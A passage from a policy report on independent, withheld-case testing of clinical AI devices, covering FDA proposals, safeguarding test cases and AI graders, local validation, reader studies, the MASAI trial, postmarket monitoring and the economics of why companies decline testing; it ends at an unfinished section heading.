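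According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also defines benchmarking as the use of "published" and reusable tests. Withheld cases could still fit this definition. A test holder could publish the task, an outline of the grading rules, the report format and some practice cases, and keep the real test cases secret.

The FDA mentions two programmes as possible models. One is its scheme for qualifying development tools, which could cover a withheld dataset. The other is the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, under which accredited laboratories test devices against recognised standards, such as those for electrical safety. The FDA generally accepts these laboratories' findings and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. A similar scheme for AI would address one of the main objections to the Coalition for Health AI's assurance laboratories, which was that the FDA would have had no authority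 over them.

However, the accreditation model depends on a detailed standard. Two laboratories that test electrical insulation at the same voltage should get nearly the same result, but their results for a chatbot could be quite different if they use different cases, simulated patients or graders, even under the same general instructions. A shared set of withheld cases would remove much of this variation, and Innolitics notes that a common exam would also let reviewers compare scores across submissions.

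### Sending test cases through a provider's interface

Many generative AI products can't run in a closed environment on the test holder's computers. The manufacturer may have the software around the foundation model but not the model, which stays on its provider's servers. Every test question then passes through the manufacturer's system to the provider, and both could keep a copy.

This can spoil the test even if both companies are honest. A provider might store the questions in routine logs to investigate misuse or faults, and another team might later use those logs for training. A conversation is also easier to learn from than a single image, because it shows which facts the simulated patient reveals and when.

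A test holder has several ways to reduce the risk:

| Protection | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A contract against storing or training on the cases | Makes misuse a breach of contract | The test holder can't easily check compliance |
| Decoy conversations | Make the test cases harder to pick out | The provider can still store everything |
| A private copy of the model on isolated servers | Keeps the cases away from the provider's ordinary systems | The provider has to agree, and the copy has to match the public service |
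| A foundation model with downloadable weights | Allows an ordinary closed test | The manufacturer may not use such a model |
| New cases for each test | Makes stored cases useless for the next test | Uses up cases quickly |

If the test holder has 5,000 cases and uses 500 new ones for each test, the supply lasts for ten tests. Ten products that each need two tests a year would use it up in six months. Each product would also be tested on different cases, which makes their scores harder to compare.

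Testing products together in scheduled sittings would use fewer cases. The test holder could require every manufacturer to freeze its product beforehand, then test all the products on the same 500 cases within a few days. No provider would have time to train a new model on the cases, and the test holder could retire them afterwards. With two sittings a year, 5,000 cases would last five years, however many products took part. But a company that missed a sitting would have to wait up to six months for the next one, unless the test holder offered a separate test with new cases for a fee.

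The interface also makes it harder to know what the test holder has tested. A hash can identify software in a container, but it can't identify a model on somebody else's server, and the provider might update that model during the test. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of updates. A test holder should require the same during the test, and record the version and date in its report.

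Innolitics has also suggested rerunning a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. This could work well with artificial or public cases, since the aim is to notice a change and not to measure accuracy on unseen patients. It would be a poor use of a withheld set, because the provider would receive the same cases every night.

The FDA is considering a voluntary arrangement in which foundation model developers give it confidential information that manufacturers could cite in their submissions. The information could include the origin of the training data, commitments to announce updates, and whether audit logs are available. It would also be useful to include what a provider stores and for how long. But the agency recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

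### Checking the graders

Graders usually judge free-text answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. The FDA suggests that the rubric should be based on clinical guidelines or approved by experts, and that the methods and pass marks should be set in advance. The rubric also has to stay secret, because a developer who knew that it rewarded mentions of seven warning signs could train the product to list all seven in every answer, whether or not this helped the patient.

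Clinicians are expensive and often disagree, so many testers use an AI model as the grader. The FDA holds that graders, including AI models, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the foundation model. If one product uses an OpenAI model and another uses a Google model, neither company's models could grade both. The test holder would need a grader from a company whose models none of the products use, or several graders whose scores it has shown to be equivalent.

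Secrecy matters even more for the grader than for the product. If the grader runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives both the question and the rubric, which together amount to an answer key. The test holder should therefore run the grader on its own computers, which probably means using a model with downloadable weights.

A common way to validate an AI grader is to have clinicians grade some of the same answers and check how often they agree. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that engineers and radiologists audit an AI grader against an acceptance rate above 95%, with a second AI model checking the grader's work. High agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If 4% of a product's answers are unsafe, a grader that called every answer safe would agree with the clinicians 96% of the time but miss every unsafe answer.

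Now suppose that the grader correctly flags 95% of the unsafe answers and correctly passes 95% of the safe ones. It would report this rate of unsafe answers:

(4% × 95%) + (96% × 5%) = 8.6%

The grader agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time, yet its report more than doubles the true rate, and over half of its flags are wrong. Validation therefore has to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately, as for any other diagnostic test. If these are known, the test holder can correct the result:

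true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (8.6% − 5%) / 90% = 4%

Innolitics also suggests having people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and leaving the rest to an AI grader. How much this helps depends on what the clinicians look at. For the grader above and 10,000 answers, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Answers clinicians grade | 95% margin around the 4% rate |
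|---|---|---|
| Clinicians grade a random 1,000, with no AI grader | 1,000 | ± 1.2 points |
| The same, combined in the best way with AI grades for all 10,000 | 1,000 | ± 1.0 point |
| AI grades all 10,000, and clinicians check every flag and a random 1,000 of the rest | about 1,860 | ± 0.5 points |
| Clinicians grade all 10,000 | 10,000 | ± 0.4 points |

Adding 9,000 AI grades to a random sample of human ones barely improves the estimate, because the grader makes more mistakes than the product does. Clinicians can remove the false alarms by checking every answer the grader flags, and the sample of unflagged answers shows roughly how many unsafe ones the grader missed. A test holder could get most of the benefit of full human grading this way with less than a fifth of the work. It would have to repeat this for each new product, because a grader that works well on short answers may work badly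 on long ones.

Using several AI graders can also help, but less so if they tend to make the same mistakes. In July 2026 Innolitics published a 1,200-question test of regulatory knowledge and used it to compare more than two dozen AI configurations. Three AI graders marked the free-text answers by majority vote. If each of three graders is wrong 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 0.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 5% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Models that have learned from much of the same text probably share some blind spots, so a majority vote can't replace checking by clinicians. Innolitics also based the answer key on its own consulting experience, so a high score partly measures agreement with Innolitics.

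### Responses to the discussion paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems, supports rigorous testing but objects to the idea of general "competency". It wants the FDA to test specific tasks under a defined intended use, such as collecting relevant information from a patient or recognising when to refer one. Withheld tests suit this approach because the test holder must define the task before choosing the cases. Testing specific tasks would also discourage companies from using a good score on one task to imply that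 their product is as capable as a doctor.

The Chamber also wants the agency to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies rather than alone. Companies know how their products work and can point out a test that is impossible to run or easy to cheat. But they have an interest in a low pass mark. They could reasonably help write the technical format and task definitions, while people without a stake in the products choose the cases and propose the pass marks.

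Health care providers have focused on who is responsible when a product fails. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument supports testing by the companies, but it doesn't count against a second, independent test, because a company can be legally responsible for its product without being the only one to test it. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, a general position that is compatible with either kind of testing.

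Device makers and radiologists had already disagreed about the need for new rules. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers before and after authorisation were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its pathways. CTA, a technology trade group, complained in a separate letter that the lack of standard methods for proving generative AI tools accurate made it harder for hospitals to adopt them and for insurers to pay for them. An independent test could address that complaint if hospitals and insurers trusted it.

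Innolitics is most interested in a different proposal, which would let the FDA accept more uncertainty before authorisation if the manufacturer monitored the product closely afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies build AI devices and get them authorised, so it could gain from a lighter process. Its point about changing products is still good, but monitoring finds many failures only after patients have been exposed to them. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

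## What a good score on a withheld set cannot show

A product can score well on a carefully built withheld set and still disappoint the hospital that buys it. The hospital's patients may differ from those in the test. Its doctors may ignore the product's good advice or follow its bad advice. A correct diagnosis may not change anyone's treatment, and newer scanners may produce images unlike those in the test.

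### Whether the result holds at a particular hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that each hospital should test a product on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. They object to treating external validation as conclusive. Their argument also applies to a withheld test, which is a stricter form of external validation.

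Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the product. The problem is worst for models that use information about how a hospital works. For example, a sepsis model might treat an order for a certain blood test as a warning sign, which helps only if doctors everywhere order that test at the same stage. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model for predicting readmissions that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

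Companies can object that a good score on a withheld set does not show how performance varies between sites, and the evidence supports them. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one US network, and the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. None of these hospitals could have predicted its own result from one pooled figure. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye screening software in clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade.

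Youssef and colleagues propose that a hospital first run the product on past records, then run it on current patients in "silent mode" (also called shadow deployment) and compare the output with the eventual diagnoses. The hospital would then use these data to fine-tune the model. But it would have to hold back some patients' data to test the fine-tuned model, and if 500 hospitals each fine-tune a product, they will be using 500 versions that no regulator has tested.

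The main reply is that many hospitals can't run a useful local test. At the Sheffield rate of 1.4%, a smaller hospital that takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year for family doctors would see about 28 lung cancers. If the product found 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 73% to 96%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would require 139 cancers. Collecting them would take about five years, and by then the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software.

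Staff are also scarce. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told the FDA that some rural and safety-net hospitals may not have the people or money for ongoing measurement, and that many of these providers have not deployed AI tools. In *RAISE*, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) recommend local checks for radiology products but concede that it is often impractical for people to check every model at every site.

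A government survey partly contradicts this. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of US hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models, and 71% had evaluated all or most. But only about half of the hospitals approached in 2024 responded, and the percentages don't distinguish a thorough test from a quick look at a few patients. The survey also covered models for billing and scheduling. An earlier study, which Healthcare Dive reported, found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done so. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which argues for local evaluation, acknowledges that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas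 do less of it.

Replacing central tests with local ones would therefore leave the poorest hospitals with the least evidence. It would also be wasteful, since hundreds of hospitals would each have to discover that a product misses most cancers. *From bedside to bench* argues more convincingly that external validation is essential but has to be repeated as patients and practices change.

In a week or two, a small hospital can measure how many of its images the software rejects, how many patients the software flags and how often it crashes, all without confirmed diagnoses. If the benchmark report gives results by disease stage and scanner, the hospital can also recalculate the expected sensitivity for its own case mix. That adjustment doesn't account for unrecorded differences, so a hospital with enough patients should still run the fuller test.

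### Whether clinicians do better with the product

A withheld test usually measures the software alone, but most products advise a clinician who makes the decision. A reader study measures the two together. Clinicians often read the same cases with and without the product, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases, and half of them start with the product in case practice improves the second reading. In a quicker design, clinicians record an opinion, then see the product's output and can revise their opinion. Both designs compare each clinician with their own unaided reading, so differences in skill between clinicians affect the result less.

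Kim and colleagues (2020) used the quicker design in a study of Lunit's mammography software, which Lunit funded. Fourteen radiologists read 320 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer:

| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.81 |
| Radiologists with the software | 0.88 |
| Software alone | 0.94 |

The software made the radiologists more accurate, but only by about half the difference between their unaided accuracy and the software's. A benchmark report would have given the software's score of 0.94, which measures neither the radiologists' accuracy when using the software nor how much they improved.

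Clinicians can lose accuracy by dismissing correct output or accepting wrong output. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied the second error by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which they said came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%. Two products with the same error rate could therefore do different amounts of harm, depending on who uses them and how persuasive their mistakes are.

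The more accurate product can even be the less useful one. Suppose that radiologists working alone find 80 of 100 cancers, and that they never change their minds about those 80:

| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the product finds alone | 90 | 85 |
| Of the 20 cancers radiologists miss, those it marks | 15 | 12 |
| Of those marks, the ones radiologists accept | 5 | 8 |
| Cancers radiologists find with the product | 85 | 88 |

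One product may score higher than another on a withheld set but also mark many harmless shadows. Radiologists may then learn to dismiss its marks, in which case the lower-scoring product would help them find more cancers.

This objection is weaker for software that works without a clinician, such as a product that passes eye photographs as healthy before anyone has looked at them. For other products, a low standalone score is still a useful warning, because software that misses most of the cancers a radiologist misses can't help much in finding them.

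A test holder could also run reader studies on withheld cases, but they are expensive. Repeating the Lunit study would take 14 × 320 × 2 = 8,960 readings, or about 300 hours at two minutes each. The readers would also see every case, so the test holder should use only a small part of the set for reader studies and retire those cases afterwards.

### Whether patients benefit

A correct flag helps a patient only if somebody acts on it and earlier treatment makes a difference. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and detecting one still counts as a success on a withheld test. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that technical measures often do not predict clinical impact, and proposes matching the study design to the type of tool.

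The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the product. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women attending breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, the AI product Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

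The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the ones found between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

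The rate of interval cancer was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI-supported programme passed. The trial gives good evidence that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't prove that interval cancers fell.

A withheld test of Transpara would have shown how well the software ranked a fixed set of mammograms, but not how radiologists would behave when they knew the scores, or how many women would return with cancer in the next two years. The trial found 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing or harmless. The trial didn't measure deaths, which would have required many more women or much longer follow-up.

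Trials are slow, however, and very few manufacturers run them. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three that measured outcomes patients would notice. MASAI took almost five years from its first patient to its main result, and a manufacturer might update its software many times in that period. Requiring a trial like this for every product that outlines an organ would be unreasonable.

If a test holder ran the version tested in a clinical trial and a new version on the same withheld cases, and the new one was at least as accurate, a regulator could be more confident that the trial's result applied to the new version too. This works only if clinicians use the new version in the same way. A changed threshold or screen layout could alter their decisions even if the software still ranked patients in the same order.

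### What changes after the test

A good score on a withheld set cannot show how a system will perform after a hospital makes changes. The hospital may buy new scanners, admit different patients or change the point at which it orders a test. De Fauw and colleagues (2018) tried an AI system for retinal scans on images from a second make of scanner, and the share of wrong referral decisions rose from 5.5% to 46.6%. It fell to 3.4% after they retrained the part of the system that interprets the raw scan.

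A withheld test can detect a change in the software, and if its cases are renewed, it can also detect some changes in equipment and patients. But only monitoring can show what is happening at a hospital now. The simplest form of monitoring checks the product's inputs. Cardoso and colleagues recommend automatic checks that each scan shows the right body part, comes from the right type of machine and has suitable settings and image quality. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes research on detecting changed inputs, monitoring outputs and finding out why performance has changed.

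Monitoring outputs is harder because the right answer often arrives months later, if at all. Take the product from the start of this report, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients a month have the disease. It normally flags 180 patients. Suppose that something changes:

| What changes | Patients flagged per month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 |
| Diseased patients rise from 100 to 150 | 220 |
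| Specificity falls from 90% to about 86% | 220 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 170 |

The hospital would probably notice a rise to 220, but it couldn't tell from the count whether more patients were ill or the software had got worse. It would probably not notice the fall to 170, because chance typically moves the monthly count by about 12. Yet the software would miss 20 diseased patients a month instead of 10. Checking 100 random unflagged patients wouldn't help much, since the hospital would expect to find about one missed case before the change and two after it. A reliable check on sensitivity needs confirmed diagnoses from many patients, which usually means combining data from several hospitals.

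The FDA has started to pay for such work. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in practice, but proposed no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* (2025). It has since given a contract to ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026 and is looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure how devices perform over time. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

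ECRI (2026) issued its own announcement on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish interactive dashboards and independent reports, and that hospitals can join until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after enrolment closes, results are unlikely before 2028. The hospitals that volunteer may be those that already monitor their software well.

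ECRI has extended its problem reporting network to AI, so clinicians can report errors that a product may have contributed to. These reports can help find unexpected failures, such as a result attached to the wrong patient, but they can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. The American College of Radiology will accredit radiology facilities for how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). This could make local monitoring more common, but the program assesses the facility, not the accuracy of each product.

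### The case for moving effort to after sale

Some people conclude that regulators should put new money into monitoring instead of more testing before sale. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, focuses mainly on products that can give different outputs for the same input. It argues that testing these products before sale is necessary but not sufficient, because some problems appear only after months of use. It opposes paying for new, independent test regimes for every type of AI device, arguing that they would duplicate the FDA's review and raise prices for smaller hospitals.

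Paragon proposes two kinds of voluntary monitoring for products that could do real harm. Products that adapt to new data would be retested periodically with the manufacturer's original test, less often if the results stayed stable. For products whose design makes their outputs unpredictable, hospitals would pool summary data on errors and safety events in a shared registry.

The first scheme is cheap and would detect whether a product's performance had drifted from its authorised level. But if the original test had a favourable case mix, repeating it would overstate the product's performance again. It also wouldn't show whether patients or scanners had changed, unless hospitals added their own cases, which Paragon would allow. The registry would detect such changes better, but a voluntary one will miss hospitals that can't spare the staff.

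AHA instead suggests letting manufacturers that submit detailed monitoring plans get several uses of a product cleared with fewer applications. It also wants manufacturers, not hospitals, to be responsible for keeping their products accurate. That is fair to hospitals, but it brings back the problem with internal data, because a manufacturer that chooses which hospitals to monitor and which errors to count can produce flattering results after sale as easily as before.

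The more basic difficulty is that a product can harm patients before monitoring detects a problem. Suppose a product has a claimed sensitivity of 90% but a true sensitivity of 70%, and hospitals use it in its first year on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have cancer. It will miss 300 cancers instead of the expected 100. Radiologists may catch many of the extra 200, but the others may not be found until the patients develop symptoms. In a withheld test with 300 cancer patients, the product would find about 210 cancers instead of the expected 270, so the shortfall would be known before any hospital had bought it.

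Monitoring deserves more money than it gets, because no test before sale can measure how a product will perform on scanners that hospitals buy later. But the argument for shifting effort from testing to monitoring is strongest for failures that are rare, local or slow to develop. If a product is inaccurate from the first day, catching the problem before sale is much cheaper and safer.

### Which evidence answers which question

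| Regulatory question | Evidence that can answer it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software as accurate as the manufacturer claims? | A withheld test on cases that match the intended use | Covers only the version and patients tested |
| Is it as accurate as a product already on sale? | Both products on the same withheld cases | The test holder needs a copy of the competitor's product |
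| Is an update at least as accurate as the old version? | Both versions on the same withheld cases | Repeated use wears out the set |
| Will it work at a particular hospital? | A local test on past records, then silent running | Small hospitals see too few diseased patients |
| Do clinicians make better decisions with it? | A reader study, or a prospective study in ordinary practice | Readers may behave differently in a study |
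| Do patients do better? | A randomised trial that measures outcomes patients would notice | Takes years and tests one way of using the product |
| Is it still accurate a year later? | Monitoring against confirmed diagnoses from many hospitals | Diagnoses arrive late, and patients are already exposed |
| Is it failing in ways nobody predicted? | Incident reports and investigations | Somebody has to notice the failure |

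## Why companies may decline independent testing

Companies rarely explain publicly why they declined an independent test. Researchers have recorded a few of their reasons, and the rest are inferred from how companies behave and what they could lose by being tested. Most of the likely reasons would also apply to a company with a good product, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a poor product than it might seem.

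### What companies and researchers have said

The best record of why companies decline independent testing is the list of reasons for withdrawing from the English eye-screening study, which include doubts about how the product would perform and too little time to deliver the software. Rudnicka and colleagues speculate that other companies may have feared poor results, but those companies did not say so.

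In a commentary on the study, Cleland and colleagues, several of whom worked on it, acknowledge that a separate evaluation is a commercial risk for a company that already has data to support its claims. They argue that an independent result would make those claims more credible and show the company where its algorithm could improve. That is a good argument for a company that expects to do well, but if the algorithm does badly, customers learn about its weaknesses at the same time as the company.

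*Vendors’ perspectives on AI implementation in medical imaging and oncology* (Stogiannos, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work for companies with authorised AI products. Of the 62 who said which parts of a product's life were hardest, 37 chose external testing and six chose internal testing. Stogiannos and colleagues suggest that complexity, cost and limits on data sharing may explain the difficulty.

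The survey didn't ask why a company would refuse an independent test, and some respondents may have been thinking of studies that their own company ran at outside hospitals. The respondents were anonymous volunteers, and several may have worked for the same company. Not all of them wanted less scrutiny. When asked what would make AI succeed in hospitals, four called for transparent testing, and one of them suggested national validation of algorithms.

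Companies' behaviour suggests that they care whether they are named. The companies in the Veterans Affairs study asked the researchers not to link products to results, and two companies in Moscow refused to let the researchers publish their products' results. Neither the request nor the refusals show that the products were bad.

### Motives that affect good products too

| Motive | Basis | Would it deter an honest company with a good product? |
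|---|---|---|
| Expecting a poor result | Some companies said so | Only if it is unsure how the product will do |
| A public result under its own name | Companies asked for anonymity or blocked publication | Yes, because a good product can have a bad test |
| Direct comparison with rivals | Inference | Yes, unless it expects to come near the top |
| Cost and engineering work | Survey answers, and companies that ran out of time | Yes, especially if it is small |
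| Exposing the software | Inference | Yes, if it doesn't trust the test holder |
| A test that doesn't fit the intended use | Inference | Yes, because the score could be misleadingly low |
| Delay | Inference | Yes, if it has to hold back a new version |
| No regulatory credit | Inference | Yes, because it still has to pay for its own study |

Companies that publish only their own data are hard to compare. An expert quoted in NICE's *Expert comments*, part of an assessment of eye-screening software for the NHS, said that none of the companies reported their results in the same way. A shared test makes comparison easier. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* names all seven lung nodule products in Project AIR, including the three that did not clearly beat the human readers, from Infervision, Siemens Healthineers and Vuno. Radiologists might still find any of the three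 useful, but salespeople for the other four can now easily use the results against them.

The engineering work depends on how the company built its product. Project AIR runs software in containers on Amazon's cloud servers, so a company that sells a desktop program or its own cloud service may have to repackage it. Companies in the English study had to get their software working on the researchers' secure server, and the researchers supplied 6,268 sample images to check that it gave the same outputs there. Shared tools can reduce this work. Zerbe and colleagues published a free program that checks whether a product works with EMPAIA's pathology platform, and outside developers connected their products without further help.

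Even a modest bill can matter to a small company. Kicky van Leeuwen, who led Project AIR, said in an interview with European Medical Journal that many AI companies struggle to earn a sustainable income. One had recently closed, and another had sold for €1 million, far less than its investors had put in.

A closed test also means giving the software to the test holder. The company may worry that the test holder will copy it, or that a detailed report will reveal the software's weaknesses to rivals. EMPAIA's experience suggests that companies guard their technical differences closely. When the team tried to agree on a common interface, it underestimated how persistently companies would use proprietary methods to gain a market advantage.

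A company has a more principled reason to refuse when a test does not match its product's intended use. Most commercial products are meant to assist a radiologist, but Project AIR tested the software alone and gave no clinical information about the patients. Its researchers listed both as limitations, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The Veterans Affairs study made products analyse every photograph, so a company whose product is designed to reject blurred images could fairly object to being tested on them. A company with a weak product can make the same objections, and an outsider may not be able to tell which company is sincere.

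Publication delays can make an independent test result less valuable to a company. Project AIR covered products on sale between June and November 2022 and published its results in January 2024. Van Leeuwen notes in *Validatie en implementatie van commerciële AI-software in de radiologie*, an article for the Dutch radiology society (NVvR), that companies may have updated their algorithms by the time a study appears. A good result for an old version is then less useful in marketing, but a bad one may still put buyers off.

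Finally, regulators don't require an independent test, and none has said that a good result would replace the company's own accuracy study. China's rules come closest, since they let a company use a third party's database for validation. Elsewhere, a company normally has to pay for the independent test as well as its own study.

### When a test is worth the risk

These motives can be combined in a simple rule. Let *p* be the company's chance of a good result, *G* what it gains from one, *L* what it loses from a bad one, and *c* the cost of taking part, including engineering and delay. A company that cares only about its average profit should submit its product if:

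pG − (1 − p)L > c

Suppose that a company has an 80% chance of a good result, which would bring in $1 million. A bad result would cost it $5 million, and taking part costs $100,000. The expected value is:

(0.8 × $1m) − (0.2 × $5m) − $0.1m = −$0.3m

The company will probably do well, but it should still decline. It would need a chance of more than 85% to make the test worthwhile. Small changes in the company's position can reverse the decision:

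| Company | Chance of a good result | Gain | Loss | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, with a good product | 80% | $1m | $5m | $0.1m | −$0.3m |
| The same, but more confident | 95% | $1m | $5m | $0.1m | +$0.6m |
| The same at 80%, but free to hide a bad result | 80% | $1m | $0 | $0.1m | +$0.7m |
| New, with few customers and a weaker product | 50% | $2m | $0.5m | $0.1m | +$0.65m |

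The new company has more reason to take part, even though its product is weaker, because it has few sales to lose. An established company could lose the commercial benefit of its authorisation and its own published data, a risk that the commentary on the English study describes. So the companies that volunteer for a test won't always be the ones with the best products.

A bad result can lose a company several times more than a good result would gain it, even if buyers react sensibly. Suppose that a product known to be good would earn $5 million more than one known to be bad. If buyers already think there is an 80% chance that the product is good, the company is probably earning about $4 million of that difference. A good result would add the other $1 million, and a bad result would take away the $4 million. On average the company gains nothing (0.8 × $1m = 0.2 × $4m), so any cost of testing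 is a reason to decline. A company should expect to profit only if it is more confident in its product than its customers are.

The loss can be larger still if buyers overreact. In *Artificial Intelligence in PET*, Sitek, Ahn and colleagues (2021), some of them employees of GE, Canon and Philips, warn that a spectacular error badly damages a product's reputation, even if the product is performing within its specifications. They also cite research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing it repeat a mistake. A public test of several thousand patients will nearly always include a few embarrassing errors. Customers will remember examples like the X-ray from Sheffield that showed a textbook sign of lung cancer, on which three products found nothing.

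A company also can't be sure that its product would pass. Sitek and colleagues describe a problem called underspecification, in which versions of the same model trained from slightly different starting points score about the same on the developer's test set but may perform differently in hospitals. The developer can't easily tell beforehand which versions will do well. A product that meets the regulator's standard can also fail by chance. In the earlier example, where the regulator wanted proof of more than 85% sensitivity, a product with a true sensitivity of 90% failed about three times in ten when tested on 300 patients with the disease. With a 70% chance of passing, the established company in the table would expect to lose $0.9 million.

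The rule also doesn't account for the risk of going out of business. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss might decline a test even if the test has a positive expected value.

A bad result does less damage if the company can be tested again. Besouw (2024) reports in *Lung nodule detection on X-ray* that Project AIR invited companies that had updated their lung nodule software to submit the new versions to a follow-up study. If the chance to return halved the loss to $2.5 million, the established company with an 80% chance of a good result would expect to gain $0.2 million and should take part. Companies that do well can also use the result to promote their software. Oxipit, whose software was one of the four that beat the human readers, mentions the study on its website.

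The dollar figures in these examples are invented, and no public data show how a good or bad result affects a company's sales. The rule shows that a company with a good product can still fear a test, but not how many of the companies that declined had good products.

### Why buyers might expect bad products to be exposed

Economists have a standard argument that none of this should protect weak products for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In both versions, a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers. The seller can stay silent but can't lie.

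Suppose that five companies sell similar products with sensitivities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. Each company has an independent result for its product, and buyers pay more for a product they believe to be more sensitive. The argument, usually called unravelling, then runs as follows:

1. If nobody publishes, buyers can't tell the products apart and assume that each has the average sensitivity, 85%.
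2. The companies with 95% and 90% are better than that, so they publish.
3. Buyers work out that a silent company must have 85%, 80% or 75%, and now assume 80%. The company with 85% therefore publishes too.
4. The remaining products average 77.5%, so the company with 80% publishes.
5. Only the worst product is left, and buyers know exactly what its maker's silence means.

If hospitals assumed the worst about any product without a published result, every company except the worst would volunteer for testing, and regulators wouldn't need to require it. But this argument holds only if publishing is free, buyers know that the company has a result, and buyers treat silence as bad news. Clinical AI meets none of these conditions well.

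### When publishing is costly

If publishing costs money, a company may stay silent even when its product is not the worst. Suppose publishing costs $100,000, and a company gains $15,000 for each percentage point that buyers add to their estimate of its product's sensitivity. The companies with 95% and 90% still publish. But the company with 85% would raise buyers' estimate only from 80% to 85%, which is worth $75,000. It stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the companies with 80% and 75%.

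A smaller reward for accuracy has the same effect as a higher cost. If each point were worth only $7,500, even the company with 95% would decline the test, because raising buyers' estimate from 85% to 95% would bring in $75,000, less than the test would cost. This could happen if hospitals chose products mainly for how well they fit into existing systems, which is a reasonable priority. Radiology Business' *Radiology AI vendors shift focus to workflow integration and enterprise value* describes companies that increasingly sell their software on this basis, to whole hospital networks instead of single departments.

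Publishing an independent test result for clinical AI involves engineering work, delay and exposure of the software. These burdens are greatest for companies whose products are hardest to package in a software container, and those products are not necessarily the least accurate.

### When buyers don't know whether a result exists

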